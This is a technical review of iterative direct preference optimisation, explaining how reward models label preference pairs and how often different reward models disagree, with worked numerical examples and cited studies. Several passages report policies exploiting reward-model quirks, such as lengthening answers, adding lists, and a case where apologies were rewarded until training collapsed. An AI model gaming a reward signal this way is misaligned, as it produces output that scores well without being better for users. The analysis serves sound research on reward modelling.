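# How reward model disagreement affects preference pair quality in iterative preference optimisation

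## How iterative training builds preference pairs

Preference optimisation trains a language model to make the better of two responses to a prompt more likely and the worse one less likely. It normally follows pre-training on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate well-written answers. The model being trained is called the policy, and a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected, is called a preference pair.

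Human comparisons are expensive, so many developers have the policy write the responses and use a reward model to label the better one. Iterative preference optimisation repeats this in rounds, using the improved policy from each round to generate responses for the next. The usual method pairs the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, which should give the clearest comparison available. But when Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, scored such pairs with another reward model that performed similarly on a public benchmark, some of the pairs were ambiguous by its scores. They inferred that much of the data is redundant and that some of it may be harmful.

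### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to predict how much a person would like the response. Developers usually make one out of a language model by replacing its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that has a single output. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, turns two such scores into a probability:

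P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, so equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, a lead of 2 gives 0.88 and a lead of 4 gives 0.98. Developers train the reward model on pairs that people have labelled by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which pushes the score of the chosen response above that of the rejected one.

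In the Bradley-Terry model, the predicted preference between two responses depends only on the reward margin, which is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding the same amount to the scores of all the responses to a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so a score of 3.1 means nothing on its own. The model also assumes that a single number per response can capture what people prefer, a simplification that the field mostly accepts because it works well enough.

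### From rewards to the DPO loss

The older way to use a reward model is reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy to raise the average score. To discourage the policy from drifting towards text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, the objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally a copy of the policy frozen after supervised fine-tuning. A coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

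Rafailov and colleagues showed how to get to the same place without reinforcement learning. Write p(y) for the probability that the policy gives to a response y, and q(y) for the probability that the reference model gives to it. The penalised objective has an exact solution:

p(y) = q(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one. The best policy is thus the reference model reweighted by reward. With β = 0.1, a response that scores 0.5 higher than another gains a factor of e^5, about 148, over it. Estimating Z is expensive, because the sum runs over every response that the model could write. But one can solve the equation for the reward:

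r(y) = β · log(p(y)/q(y)) + β · log Z

Z is the same for every response to a given prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences, so Z cancels. Substituting what remains into the reward model's training loss gives the loss of direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

loss = −log σ( β · log(p(chosen)/q(chosen)) − β · log(p(rejected)/q(rejected)) )

The implicit reward, β · log(p(y)/q(y)), is a score that compares any DPO-trained model with its reference model. Deng and colleagues later use it as a second way to judge preference pairs.

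At the start of training, the policy and the reference are usually the same model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose that after some training, the chosen response's log-probability has risen by 2 relative to the reference and the rejected response's has fallen by 8. With β = 0.1, the implicit margin is 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the loss has dropped to 0.31. The loss would be the same if the chosen response's log-probability had fallen by 2 and the rejected response's by 12, because DPO constrains only the gap between them.

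The reward model's score determines which response is labelled "chosen", but it does not appear in this loss. How strongly a pair updates the policy therefore depends only on the implicit rewards, whether the pair's reward margin is 0.1 or 6.

### One round of iterative DPO

Original DPO is an offline method, so its preference pairs are fixed before training begins. Iterative DPO applies the same loss over repeated rounds. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives an open recipe for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which is a good example to follow because most later work resembles it.

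The paper splits 60,000 prompts into three rounds of 20,000. In each round, the current policy generates several responses to every prompt (the paper gives the number as 8 in one place and 16 in another), half at a sampling temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7. A higher temperature gives more varied text. These responses are on-policy, meaning that they come from the model being trained. The reward model scores them all. The highest scorer becomes the chosen response, the lowest becomes the rejected one, and the rest go unused. If the chosen and rejected responses are identical, the prompt yields no pair. DPO then makes two passes over all the pairs collected so far, starting from the previous round's final weights. The updated policy generates the responses for the next round.

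This selection produces a max–min pair. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) formally states the rule as choosing, from all ordered pairs of sampled responses, the one in which the first response is most likely to beat the second. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the pair with the largest reward margin.

Max–min selection pairs the highest-scored response with the lowest-scored one. It needs few evaluations, since a scalar reward model can rank N responses with only N evaluations, whereas comparing them two at a time takes many more. Exploration theory also supports it. Dong and colleagues treat "best of eight" and "worst of eight" as two different policies derived from the current one, and argue that comparisons are most useful for training when the policies differ as much as possible. Other rules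 exist, such as random pairs or pairs with a moderate gap, but max–min is common in practice. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), for instance, describes iterative DPO runs that use this rule with eight responses per prompt.

Methods differ in which model they use as the reference. Dong and colleagues keep the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference in every round, while *AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaces it each round with the latest policy. A fixed reference means the penalty applies to the policy's total distance from its starting point, whereas updating the reference resets that distance to zero each round, so the policy can keep drifting for as long as the rounds continue.

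### One prompt, five responses

In this example with invented scores, the policy writes five responses to the prompt "Why does bread rise?" and the reward model scores them as follows.

| Response | What it is like | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Correct, two sentences | 1.8 |
| B | Correct, long, with headings | 3.1 |
| C | Correct, one clear paragraph | 2.9 |
| D | Confuses yeast with baking soda | 0.6 |
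| E | Correct but breaks off halfway | 1.5 |

Five responses allow ten pairs, and max–min selection keeps only the one with B as the chosen response and D as the rejected one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, their margin of 2.5 corresponds to a 92% chance that a person would prefer B. Training will make B more likely relative to D. It will not use C, although C scores only 0.2 below B, which corresponds to a 55% chance that a person would prefer B to C.

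Now suppose the five responses to another prompt score 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. The rule still pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest, although the margin is only 0.3 and the implied probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred is 57%. This pair enters the training set with the same kind of label as the bread pair.

### Who does the scoring

Implementations differ more in where the scores come from than in the loop itself. The most common source is a separate reward model that stays frozen throughout. It may give each response a number, as Dong and colleagues' model does, or compare responses directly, as does PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter ranking model used in much of the academic work. Deng and colleagues study model-generated pairs on two datasets, both built with PairRM. For each prompt, an instruction-tuned Llama or Mistral model wrote five responses, and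 the ones PairRM scored highest and lowest became the pair.

A general language model can take the reward model's place. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a method called online AI feedback, in which the current policy generates two responses and another language model, following a written instruction, picks the better one. Because the policy generates only two responses, they form the pair without a search for the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

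Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, went further and let the policy judge its own responses. The policy, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, wrote four responses per prompt and graded each from 0 to 5 against written criteria. Yuan and colleagues averaged three gradings of each response, because single gradings varied from run to run, then paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest and discarded ties. This gave 3,964 pairs in the first round of DPO and 6,942 in the second. The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% before these rounds to 15.4% after the first and 20.4% after the second, and its agreement with human rankings also improved. This approach is attractive because the judge improves along with the policy, whereas a frozen reward model does not. It is less clear whether such a judge is good enough to begin with. Shen and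 colleagues tried a language model as judge, found it weaker than PairRM, and went back to PairRM.

When a task has an answer key, solutions can be scored without a subjective judgement. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. For each problem, the policy generated 30 solutions, each with its reasoning and a final answer. The researchers sorted these into correct and incorrect groups by final answer, then formed ten pairs, each with a correct solution as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected. All solutions within a group have the same score, so max–min selection can't distinguish between them.

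They also added a second term to the loss that directly raises the probability of the chosen response, because that probability fell under plain DPO in their runs. After one round, accuracy with this term was 73.1%, compared with 61.8% for plain DPO on the same pairs and 55.6% for the untrained model. Three more rounds raised it to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%. Even these labels are imperfect, because the check covers only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty steps counts as chosen.

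### Where developers use it now

DPO is still used alongside reinforcement learning. *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting training data, lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three usual parts of post-training. Recent model reports often mention online DPO, which is the same loop with rounds short enough that the pairs always come from the current policy or one very close to it.

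The technical report *Ministral 3* (2026) describes applying online DPO to reasoning models after reinforcement learning, to bring them closer to user preferences and improve their conversation. The developers remove the model's thinking text before passing the response to the reward model. They use the same procedure for their models without a reasoning mode. The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) also describes online DPO as an additional alignment step, but includes the reward model's predicted probability in the loss, so an ambiguous pair, such as one at 55%, teaches only a slight preference. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use the loss of Pang and colleagues to make models less likely to side with whoever is asking for advice. A frozen copy of the model plays the people affected by the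 user's conduct, and a response that all of them accept is chosen over one that any of them vetoes. They rebuild the pairs each epoch and keep the reference model at its starting point.

In all three cases the training concerns conversation or advice, where there is often no answer key to fall back on.

### Why the pairs have to be new each round

A fixed dataset covers a small part of what a policy might write, and the policy's responses change during training. Dong and colleagues cite a measurement from the training of an early Claude model in which the average ratio of the trained policy's probability for a response to the initial policy's exceeded e^25, or about 70 billion. After a shift that large, comparisons between older responses give little guidance on the new ones, so iterative training collects new pairs that contain the current policy's mistakes.

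Dong and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 10.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 22.5% after offline DPO and 31.3% after iterative DPO. The benchmark has 805 prompts, and a GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the share of comparisons won, adjusted for response length. Iterative DPO differs from offline DPO in several ways, however. Offline DPO as they describe it uses no separate reward model, so the improvement from offline to iterative DPO could come from the fresh responses or from the reward model that labels them.

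Shen and colleagues separated the effect of new responses from the effect of new labels, at least for a single round of training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 60,000 pairs and got a length-controlled win rate of 20.4% with existing responses and GPT-4's labels. Relabelling those responses with PairRM gave almost the same result, 20.8%. Replacing them with the policy's own responses, still ranked by PairRM, gave 23.7%. They also found that dividing a fixed number of pairs into more, smaller rounds raised the best performance and made training more stable, up to a point. Pang and colleagues had a similar result in mathematics, where adding a second round helped more than doubling the number of pairs in a single round (78.0% against 74.8%).

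Zhang and colleagues doubt that fresh responses fully explain the gains from iterative DPO. They trained Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters with offline and iterative DPO, starting from the same data. A "golden" reward model labelled that data and scored the final policies. Iterative DPO still did better at both sizes, even though a reward model learned from the data cannot contain more information than the data does. They argue that this happens because a separate reward model extracts the preferences better than a policy can through its implicit reward. When they tested both on newly generated responses, the separate model's rankings agreed more closely with those of another reward model. This evidence is limited because the policies are small and accuracy was measured against a reward model. If the result holds for larger models, part of what iterative DPO gains depends on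 how well the reward model ranks the policy's responses.

### How ranking errors become labels

That ranking goes into the training data without human review, and the loss uses only the order of the two responses. Deng and colleagues express the quantity behind a label as the true reward difference plus an error term, r(chosen) − r(rejected) + ζ. When the error is negative and larger in magnitude than the true difference, the label tends to be wrong, and DPO trains the policy towards the worse response.

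Reward model errors too small to reverse a pair's label still matter. If the reward model in the bread example gave B one point too many because B is long, B's correct score would be 2.1, and C, with 2.9, should have been the chosen response. The label would still be correct, since B is better than D, but the policy would learn from a long answer with headings instead of a clear paragraph. Reversing the label would take errors totalling more than 2.5 points, compared with just over 0.3 for the prompt whose scores ran from 1.9 to 2.2. Building pairs from the extremes also makes scoring errors more likely, because the highest of several noisy scores is more likely than the others to be an overestimate, and the lowest an underestimate.

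A real reward model's error rate depends on the responses it compares. On RewardBench, a test set for reward models, Dong and colleagues' reward model picked the better response in 99.4% of the ordinary chat pairs but only 65.1% of the hard ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Pairs from iterative training may be more like the hard ones. Shen and colleagues found that two responses from the same policy resemble each other much more than responses from different models do, and they therefore expect reward models to have trouble ranking them.

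The best-documented reward model error is a preference for longer responses. Across responses to the same prompt, Dong and colleagues measured an average correlation between score and length of 0.19 for UltraRM-13B, an older reward model, and 0.06 for their own. These correlations are weak, but they favour longer responses on prompt after prompt, so training does not average them out as it might random errors. When Shen and colleagues switched from existing responses to the policy's own, the trained model's answers grew from an average of 1,623 characters to 2,198, and further rounds made the problem worse. They partly blamed the DPO loss itself. In a loop with a frozen reward model, the same model scores each new batch of responses, which comes from a policy that has already learned to write longer.

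## How often reward models rank the same pair differently

Nobody reviews these labels, so the easiest way to check one is to score the pair with a second reward model. If the second model also scores the chosen response higher, that is some evidence that the label is correct. If it scores the rejected response higher, this is called a ranking reversal, and one of the two models has ranked the pair incorrectly.

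Deng and colleagues used a second reward model to score max–min pairs from iterative training. It gave some pairs margins that were near zero or negative, even though its accuracy on RewardBench was similar to the first model's.

This result appears as a plot of the margins under two reward models, which the text doesn't name. The only reward model the text names for computing margins is Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, the best of its size on RewardBench at the time. The plot is good evidence that a wide margin under one reward model can be narrow under another, but neither the text nor the appendix gives the share of pairs that the two models rank in opposite order.

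Two reward models with similar benchmark accuracy can still rank many pairs differently. If each ranks 70% of a benchmark's pairs correctly, they disagree on none of the pairs when they make mistakes on the same ones, about 42% when their mistakes are independent, and about 60% when their mistakes never overlap. If each is 95% accurate, they disagree on at most 10% of the benchmark's pairs, but they could disagree more often on a policy's responses, which may be harder to rank.

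The same figure also compares margins from different kinds of reward. Deng and colleagues plotted Skywork's margin for each pair in UltraFeedback, a fixed dataset of about 61,000 pairs, against an implicit margin from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They had trained the Llama model with DPO on only 2,000 randomly chosen pairs. The two margins correlated weakly, but implicit margins from models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters correlated strongly. In the appendix, they repeat both comparisons on other datasets and describe the correlations as minimal and high, respectively, without giving coefficients.

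The strong correlation doesn't show that the small models are right, because models with similar training can make the same mistakes. The weak correlation is hard to attribute to any one cause, because Skywork differs from the small model in size, training data and how it produces a score.

### Five measures of agreement

Two reward models can also have weakly correlated margins even when they rank most pairs the same way. For example, if both models give every pair a positive margin but the sizes of their margins are unrelated, the correlation and the reversal rate are both zero.

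| Measure | What it compares | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal rate | The order of the two responses in a given pair | The size of the margins, so a margin of 0.01 counts as full agreement |
| Margin correlation | The sizes of two models' margins across many pairs | Whether the margins have the same sign |
| Rank correlation | The order of all N responses to a prompt | Whether the differences are at the extremes, which max–min selection uses, or in the middle, which it discards |
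| Agreement on the top response | The highest-scored of N responses | The rejected response, and how close the runner-up was |
| Exact-pair agreement | The highest-scored and lowest-scored responses together | Whether two different pairs would teach the same thing |

In the bread example from the previous section, the first reward model scored the five answers A to E at 1.8, 3.1, 2.9, 0.6 and 1.5. Suppose a second reward model scores them at 2.3, 2.0, 2.7, 0.9 and 0.7. The first model ranks them B, C, A, E, D, while the second ranks them C, A, B, D, E.

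The second model reverses three of the ten possible pairs: B with C, B with A, and E with D. Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, is 0.6. The models rank different responses first, and max–min selection would choose B over D from the first model's scores and C over E from the second's, so exact-pair agreement is zero. However, B still beats D under the second model, with a margin of 1.1 instead of 2.5, so the first model's pair would keep its label.

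The measures also have different chance levels. Two models that score at random agree on the order of a pair half the time, on the top response of eight one time in eight, and on the exact pair from eight responses one time in 56. An exact-pair agreement of 20% is therefore far above chance, while a reversal rate of 50% means that the models agree on the order of a pair no more often than chance.

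The reversal rate on the pairs that enter training is the most relevant of these measures for label errors. Exact-pair agreement instead shows how much of the training set would change if a developer switched reward models.

### Reward models that differ only in their random seeds

The most systematic measurements on a policy's own responses are from 2023 and concern models much smaller than current ones. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much reward models differ when their training is almost identical. They pre-trained five copies of T5, an early Google language model, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion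 parameters.

The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out pairs from the datasets they were trained on. At the largest size, they matched the human label on average for 71.4% of pairs of Reddit post summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% of pairs of assistant replies (standard deviation 0.6 points).

Eisenstein and colleagues then had a policy generate up to 64 responses to each prompt and checked how often two reward models picked the same one as best. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter models, split by whether the two reward models came from the same pre-trained copy.

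| Responses per prompt | Chance | Summaries, same copy | Summaries, different copies | Dialogue, same copy | Dialogue, different copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 85.9% | 78.1% | 86.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | 25% | 74.3% | 61.8% | 74.6% | 66.6% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 65.5% | 50.3% | 63.5% | 53.6% |
| 16 | 6.3% | 56.7% | 40.0% | 54.7% | 43.6% |
| 32 | 3.1% | 49.7% | 32.3% | 46.6% | 34.5% |
| 64 | 1.6% | 43.3% | 26.2% | not tested | not tested |

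Two reward models from different copies agree on the best of eight responses, a common number in iterative DPO, about half the time. Larger reward models did not consistently agree more. Between models from different copies, agreement on the best of 16 responses fell from 44.7% at the smallest size to 40.0% at the largest for summaries, but rose from 40.6% to 43.6% for dialogue. Between models from the same copy, agreement fell on both tasks, from 69.5% to 56.7% for summaries and from 62.0% to 54.7% for dialogue.

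With only two responses, disagreeing about the better one reverses the ranking, so the row for two responses gives a reversal rate for pairs of on-policy responses that nobody selected for a wide margin. Across both tasks and all three sizes, reward models from different copies, which differed only in random seed, ranked between 19% and 22% of pairs in opposite orders. For models from the same copy, the rate was between 10% and 14%.

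Agreement falls further down the table, but much of the disagreement is between responses that are nearly tied. Among the largest summarisation models, a random response scored 0.67 on average, and the best of 64 scored 2.88 according to the model that picked it. Reward models from different copies gave those picks an average of 2.35. By their scores, the gain over a random response was 76% as large, even though they would have picked the same response only 26% of the time. The 76% figure barely changes as the number of responses rises from two to 64.

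### From random pairs to max–min pairs

These results do not include a reversal rate for max–min pairs, but a rough calculation can supply one. Suppose that, for any prompt, the scores from two reward models follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of ρ. The probability that they order a random pair differently is then:

reversal rate = arccos(ρ) / π

The 21.9% rate for summaries implies a ρ of 0.77. The confirmed share of the gain gives a separate estimate of 0.76, because it should equal ρ under the same assumptions. The closeness of the two estimates suggests that the assumptions are not badly wrong for these models.

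When one model selects the highest and lowest of five responses, the gap between their scores averages 2.3 standard deviations, compared with 1.1 for a random pair, so the other model has to differ by much more to reverse the order. With ρ at 0.77, it reverses about 5% of these pairs, compared with 22% of random ones. Max–min selection should therefore remove most reversals, an advantage that doesn't show up in how often the models agree on the top response.

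The 5% is probably optimistic for iterative training, because the calculation assumes that every prompt produces responses with the same spread of quality. When all five responses are almost equally good, as in the earlier example with scores from 1.9 to 2.2, scoring error has more influence on which ones score highest and lowest, so the second model is less likely to agree with the ranking. The calculation also uses responses from a policy that has not yet trained against either reward model.

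Eisenstein and colleagues trained summarisation policies with reinforcement learning, sampled five responses per prompt every 2,000 steps, and measured the rank correlation between pairs of reward models on those responses. The correlation fell during training, most sharply when the penalty for moving away from the reference model was weak. It was lower throughout for reward models fine-tuned from different pretrained copies. If iterative DPO behaves the same way, a second reward model would disagree with more of the labels in round three than in round one. This is an extrapolation, because the policies were trained with PPO on scores rather than with DPO on pairs.

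None of the five measures can detect a mistake that both reward models make. In the same study, policies trained for helpfulness began to write lists. For three of five reward models, and for the average of all five, about half of the policy's answers eventually contained a list, compared with about 8% of the responses in the human preference data. When a policy was trained against the averaged reward to write summaries, its summaries doubled in length. Averaging generally helped. When a larger reward model compared a summary chosen from 64 with one from the starting policy, the chosen summary won 85.3% of the time if a single reward model had picked it and 90.0% if the average of five from different copies had. But averaging could not correct a preference that all five shared, and a pair labelled because of such a preference would pass a check by any of them.

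### When only the scoring formula changes

Fewer papers measure exact-pair agreement. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) did so in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, while training a model to reconstruct a text from a language model's internal activations. The task is unusual, but each pair consists of the highest- and lowest-scored of eight candidate reconstructions, much as in iterative DPO.

The reward combines up to three scores. A gist score measures whether the reconstruction supports a correct answer to a question about the text's overall meaning. A detail score does the same for a question about a specific fact. An anchor score measures the overlap in names and numbers between the reconstruction and the original text. The language model Qwen3-32B both answers the questions and grades the answers from 0 to 4, while a fixed rule computes the anchor score.

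Zhao and colleagues compared 14 ways of combining these scores on the same 30,000 inputs and 240,000 candidates. Raising the weight of the anchor score from 20% to 30% left the selected pair unchanged for 97.8% of inputs. A formula that averaged gist and detail selected the same pair as gist alone for 60.2% of inputs, and the same pair as the anchor score alone for 14.2%. Two formulas would select the same pair by chance for around 2% of inputs.

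These percentages cover only inputs for which both formulas produced an eligible pair. A pair is eligible if its margin is large enough, the chosen reconstruction isn't highly repetitive, and the chosen reconstruction overlaps with the original's names and numbers at least as well as the rejected one does. An input with an eligible pair under only one formula doesn't count as a disagreement, although it would change the training set. Zhao and colleagues report the overlap between the sets of eligible inputs separately, and it follows the same pattern.

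The 60.2% figure also overstates the conflict between the two formulas. A gist score can take only five values, so among eight candidates some must tie. Adding the detail score breaks some of those ties and changes which candidate ranks first, without reversing any order the gist score had set.

The training results fit this reading. Before DPO, the model scored 0.254 on gist and 0.335 on detail. One round of DPO using gist alone raised these scores to 0.363 and 0.422, and one round using the gist-and-detail average raised them to 0.341 and 0.417. The two formulas gave similar improvements even though they selected different pairs for about 40% of the inputs they shared. Training on the anchor score alone left gist and detail almost unchanged, at 0.249 and 0.338. In these runs, low exact-pair agreement went with different training results only when the formulas measured different things.

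All of these formulas use one set of grades from one judge, so the study leaves out disagreement between separately trained models. It does compare five language models as judges, each grading the same 2,000 answers about 1,000 documents. The rank correlations among the three strongest were between 0.873 and 0.881, which seems to indicate far more agreement than the T5 reward models showed.

However, that comparison pools answers about different documents. Some documents are much easier to reconstruct than others, and any competent judge will give higher grades to answers about the easier ones. This raises the correlation but doesn't help build preference pairs, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Two judges could correlate at 0.88 across documents and still often disagree about which of two reconstructions of one document is better. For pair quality, the useful measure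 is the rank correlation within each prompt, as in the reinforcement-learning experiment above.

### Implicit rewards against a separate reward model

Skywork's margins correlate weakly with the implicit ones, which leaves open whether implicit rewards would also disagree with a separate reward model trained on the same data. The Pythia experiment by Zhang and colleagues, described in the previous section, comes close to answering this. Their separate reward model and their DPO policy started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and trained on the same dialogue preferences, with the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size. The reward model had one extra layer that outputs a score.

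On newly generated responses, the separate reward model was more accurate than the implicit reward, as judged by the "golden" reward model, which is built on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral. Accuracy here is one minus the reversal rate against the golden model, so the implicit reward reversed more pairs. Both used the same data and starting weights, so a difference in the form of the reward is enough to produce some disagreement.

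Zhang and colleagues also found that the separate model's predicted probabilities were closer to the golden model's. This result is less secure than the accuracy result, because their printed formula for the implicit probability omits the coefficient β. Since β is normally well below 1, omitting it pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1. If the experiment used the formula as printed, that alone would make the implicit model look overconfident. The accuracy result would not change, because β affects the size of a margin but not its sign.

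Both results are also open to doubt because the golden model is itself a separate reward model, and may share biases with the other separate model that have little to do with human preference. Agreement with the golden model is therefore a fair measure of reversals, but a weaker measure of which model is right.

### Pairs from fixed datasets

The results since the discussion of margin correlations concern responses from the model in training or a similar one. Fixed datasets differ in two ways that affect agreement. Their responses often come from several models or from people, so the two responses in a pair tend to be less alike. Their labels also don't come from the reward model that checks them, so a reversal means that the reward model disagrees with a human or another labeller.

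The accuracy figures from Eisenstein and colleagues can be read as the rates at which reward models reverse human labels. Their largest group of 25 reward models scored the rejected response higher in about 29% of summary pairs and 31% of dialogue pairs, although all of them had trained on labels from the same source. A single larger model with the same training data reversed 20.5% and 28.5%. On the policy's own responses, two reward models from different copies reversed each other on 22% and 19% of pairs. The comparison is loose because the pairs are different, but the reward models appear to agree with one another at least as well as they agree with people, so agreement between them is an optimistic estimate of their agreement with human preference.

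Deng and colleagues examined three fixed datasets: the same kind of Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues, and UltraFeedback. In all three, Skywork's margins and the implicit margins cluster around zero. The researchers interpret this as a sign of ambiguous labels.

However, how ambiguous a near-zero margin is depends on its scale. For one of their baselines, Deng and colleagues treat any margin between −1 and 1 as near zero, for both kinds of reward. For a reward model that follows the Bradley–Terry formula, a margin of 1 means a 73% chance that a person prefers the chosen response, which is a fairly clear preference. Their implicit margin leaves out β, so with β at 0.1, the value they use for most of their training, a margin of 1 means a chance of only 52%. Counts of near-zero pairs are therefore not comparable between the two rewards.

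Their experiments also imply a minimum rate of reversals. For each dataset, they removed extreme outliers and then collected the 2,000 pairs with the lowest Skywork margins. If all 2,000 margins were below zero, Skywork reversed at least 2.2% of the 92,858 summary pairs, 2.3% of the 86,372 dialogue pairs and 3.3% of the 61,135 UltraFeedback pairs. The true rates could be many times higher, because they collected a fixed number of pairs rather than every pair with a negative margin.

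## Why reward models disagree and what disagreement says about errors

A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, and many scoring rules fit the same set about equally well. The random seed affects which rule a training run learns. That is why the T5 reward models ranked about a fifth of random pairs differently from one another despite nearly identical accuracy.

Small differences in training data can have large effects on a reward model's scores. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, deleted every example containing a list from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. Given two versions of an answer that differed only in whether they used a list, the model scored the list version higher 51% of the time. Adding pairs in which the list version won, equal to 0.7% of the data, raised this to 77.5%. The same amount of data favouring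 bold text raised the figure for bold from 57.5% to 88%. Such biases also arise by accident. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies, and the policy exploited this until training collapsed.

Scores can also conflict because they measure different things. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) gives the example of a pair with a large margin from a separate reward model and a large implicit margin. Choosing pairs with large margins from the separate model favours this pair, but choosing pairs with small implicit margins disfavours it because the policy already separates the two responses. A small implicit margin may therefore mean only that the policy has not learned the pair yet.

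Disagreement also grows on responses unlike those in the training data. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) calls generalisation to new prompts, responses and policies the central obstacle in reward modelling. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) explains the problem by splitting a reward into a true part and a spurious part. In the training data, for example, longer answers may be better because short ones omit information. If the policy's answers are all complete, extra length adds nothing useful, but a reward model that learned to reward length will still score longer answers higher. Another reward model may have learned a different shortcut, and the two will rank the same answers differently.

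Finally, reward models may disagree because two responses from one policy are almost equally good. Suppose that each model's margin equals the true margin plus an independent normal error with standard deviation 1. Two models then disagree on 4% of pairs when the true margin is 2, 27% when it is 1, and 49% when it is 0.2. Disagreement about near-ties is therefore common even between good reward models, but a wrong label on a near-tie does less harm because the rejected response is nearly as good as the chosen one.

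### Two scores with a correlation of 0.5

An example with invented numbers shows how these errors affect max–min pairs. Suppose one reward model, the labelling model, builds the pairs and another, the checking model, scores them. For any prompt, each model's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. (The estimate for the T5 models was about 0.77.) By the arccosine formula from the previous section, the checking model reverses the labelling model's preference in a third of random pairs.

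The highest of five such scores averages 1.16 and the lowest −1.16, so the labelling model's margin for a max–min pair averages 2.33. With a correlation of 0.5, the checking model's expected margin is half the labelling model's, or 1.16 on average. For a given labelling margin m, the checking margin varies around m/2 with a standard deviation of 1.22, and the probability of a reversal is:

P(reversal) = Φ(−0.5m / 1.22)

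Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Averaged over all the margins five responses can produce, the reversal rate is about 18.5%.

Max–min selection, which pairs the highest-scored response with the lowest-scored one, reduces reversals, where the worse response is labelled as preferred. It also exaggerates the margin between the two responses, because errors in the selecting model's scores help to put a response first or last. A second model used to check the pair does not repeat those errors, so it gives a smaller margin.

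Estimating how many labels are wrong also requires assuming that each score is the response's true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with the same variance as the quality. This assumption also produces a correlation of 0.5. The table compares three ways of choosing a pair. The middle column is for pairing the highest-scoring response with a random one of the other four.

| | Random pair | Best and random of five | Max–min pair of five |
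|---|---|---|---|
| Average margin, labelling model | 1.13 | 1.45 | 2.33 |
| Average margin, checking model | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.16 |
| Reversal rate | 33% | 29% | 18.5% |
| Wrong labels | 25% | 20% | 8% |

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested the assumption of normal errors on ten reward models that differed in how many of their training labels had been randomly flipped. They treated each model in turn as the true standard and used the others to pick the best of n responses. When the standard was the model trained on unflipped labels, picking from more responses caused almost no decline in true quality. When the standard was the model with 15% of its labels flipped, quality eventually declined with nearly every other model doing the picking, even though some of these models matched their standard about as accurately as models in the first case. Independent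 normal errors would not cause such a decline.

### When the largest errors are at the extremes

Suppose that 5% of responses contain a quirk, such as an apology, that adds 4 points to the labelling model's score but has nothing to do with quality. With five responses per prompt, 23% of prompts have at least one such response, which is almost always chosen. If the quirk doesn't affect the checking model's score, that model reverses about 35% of these pairs. The overall reversal rate rises from 18.5% to about 22%, and the share of wrong labels rises from 8% to about 13%. Reversals rise less among random pairs, from 33% to 35%, because selecting for extreme scores also selects for the quirk.

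Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) work out in *Whether or Where?* when a high score stops being informative. If errors are normal, very large errors are so rare that a very high score is still better explained by high quality, and choosing the highest-scoring response from a larger set keeps helping. If errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, the benefit levels off. With even heavier tails, such as those of Student's t distribution, the highest-scoring of very many responses is no better on average than a random one. Even with normal errors, the highest-scoring response can be worse than a random one if errors are largest for poor responses.

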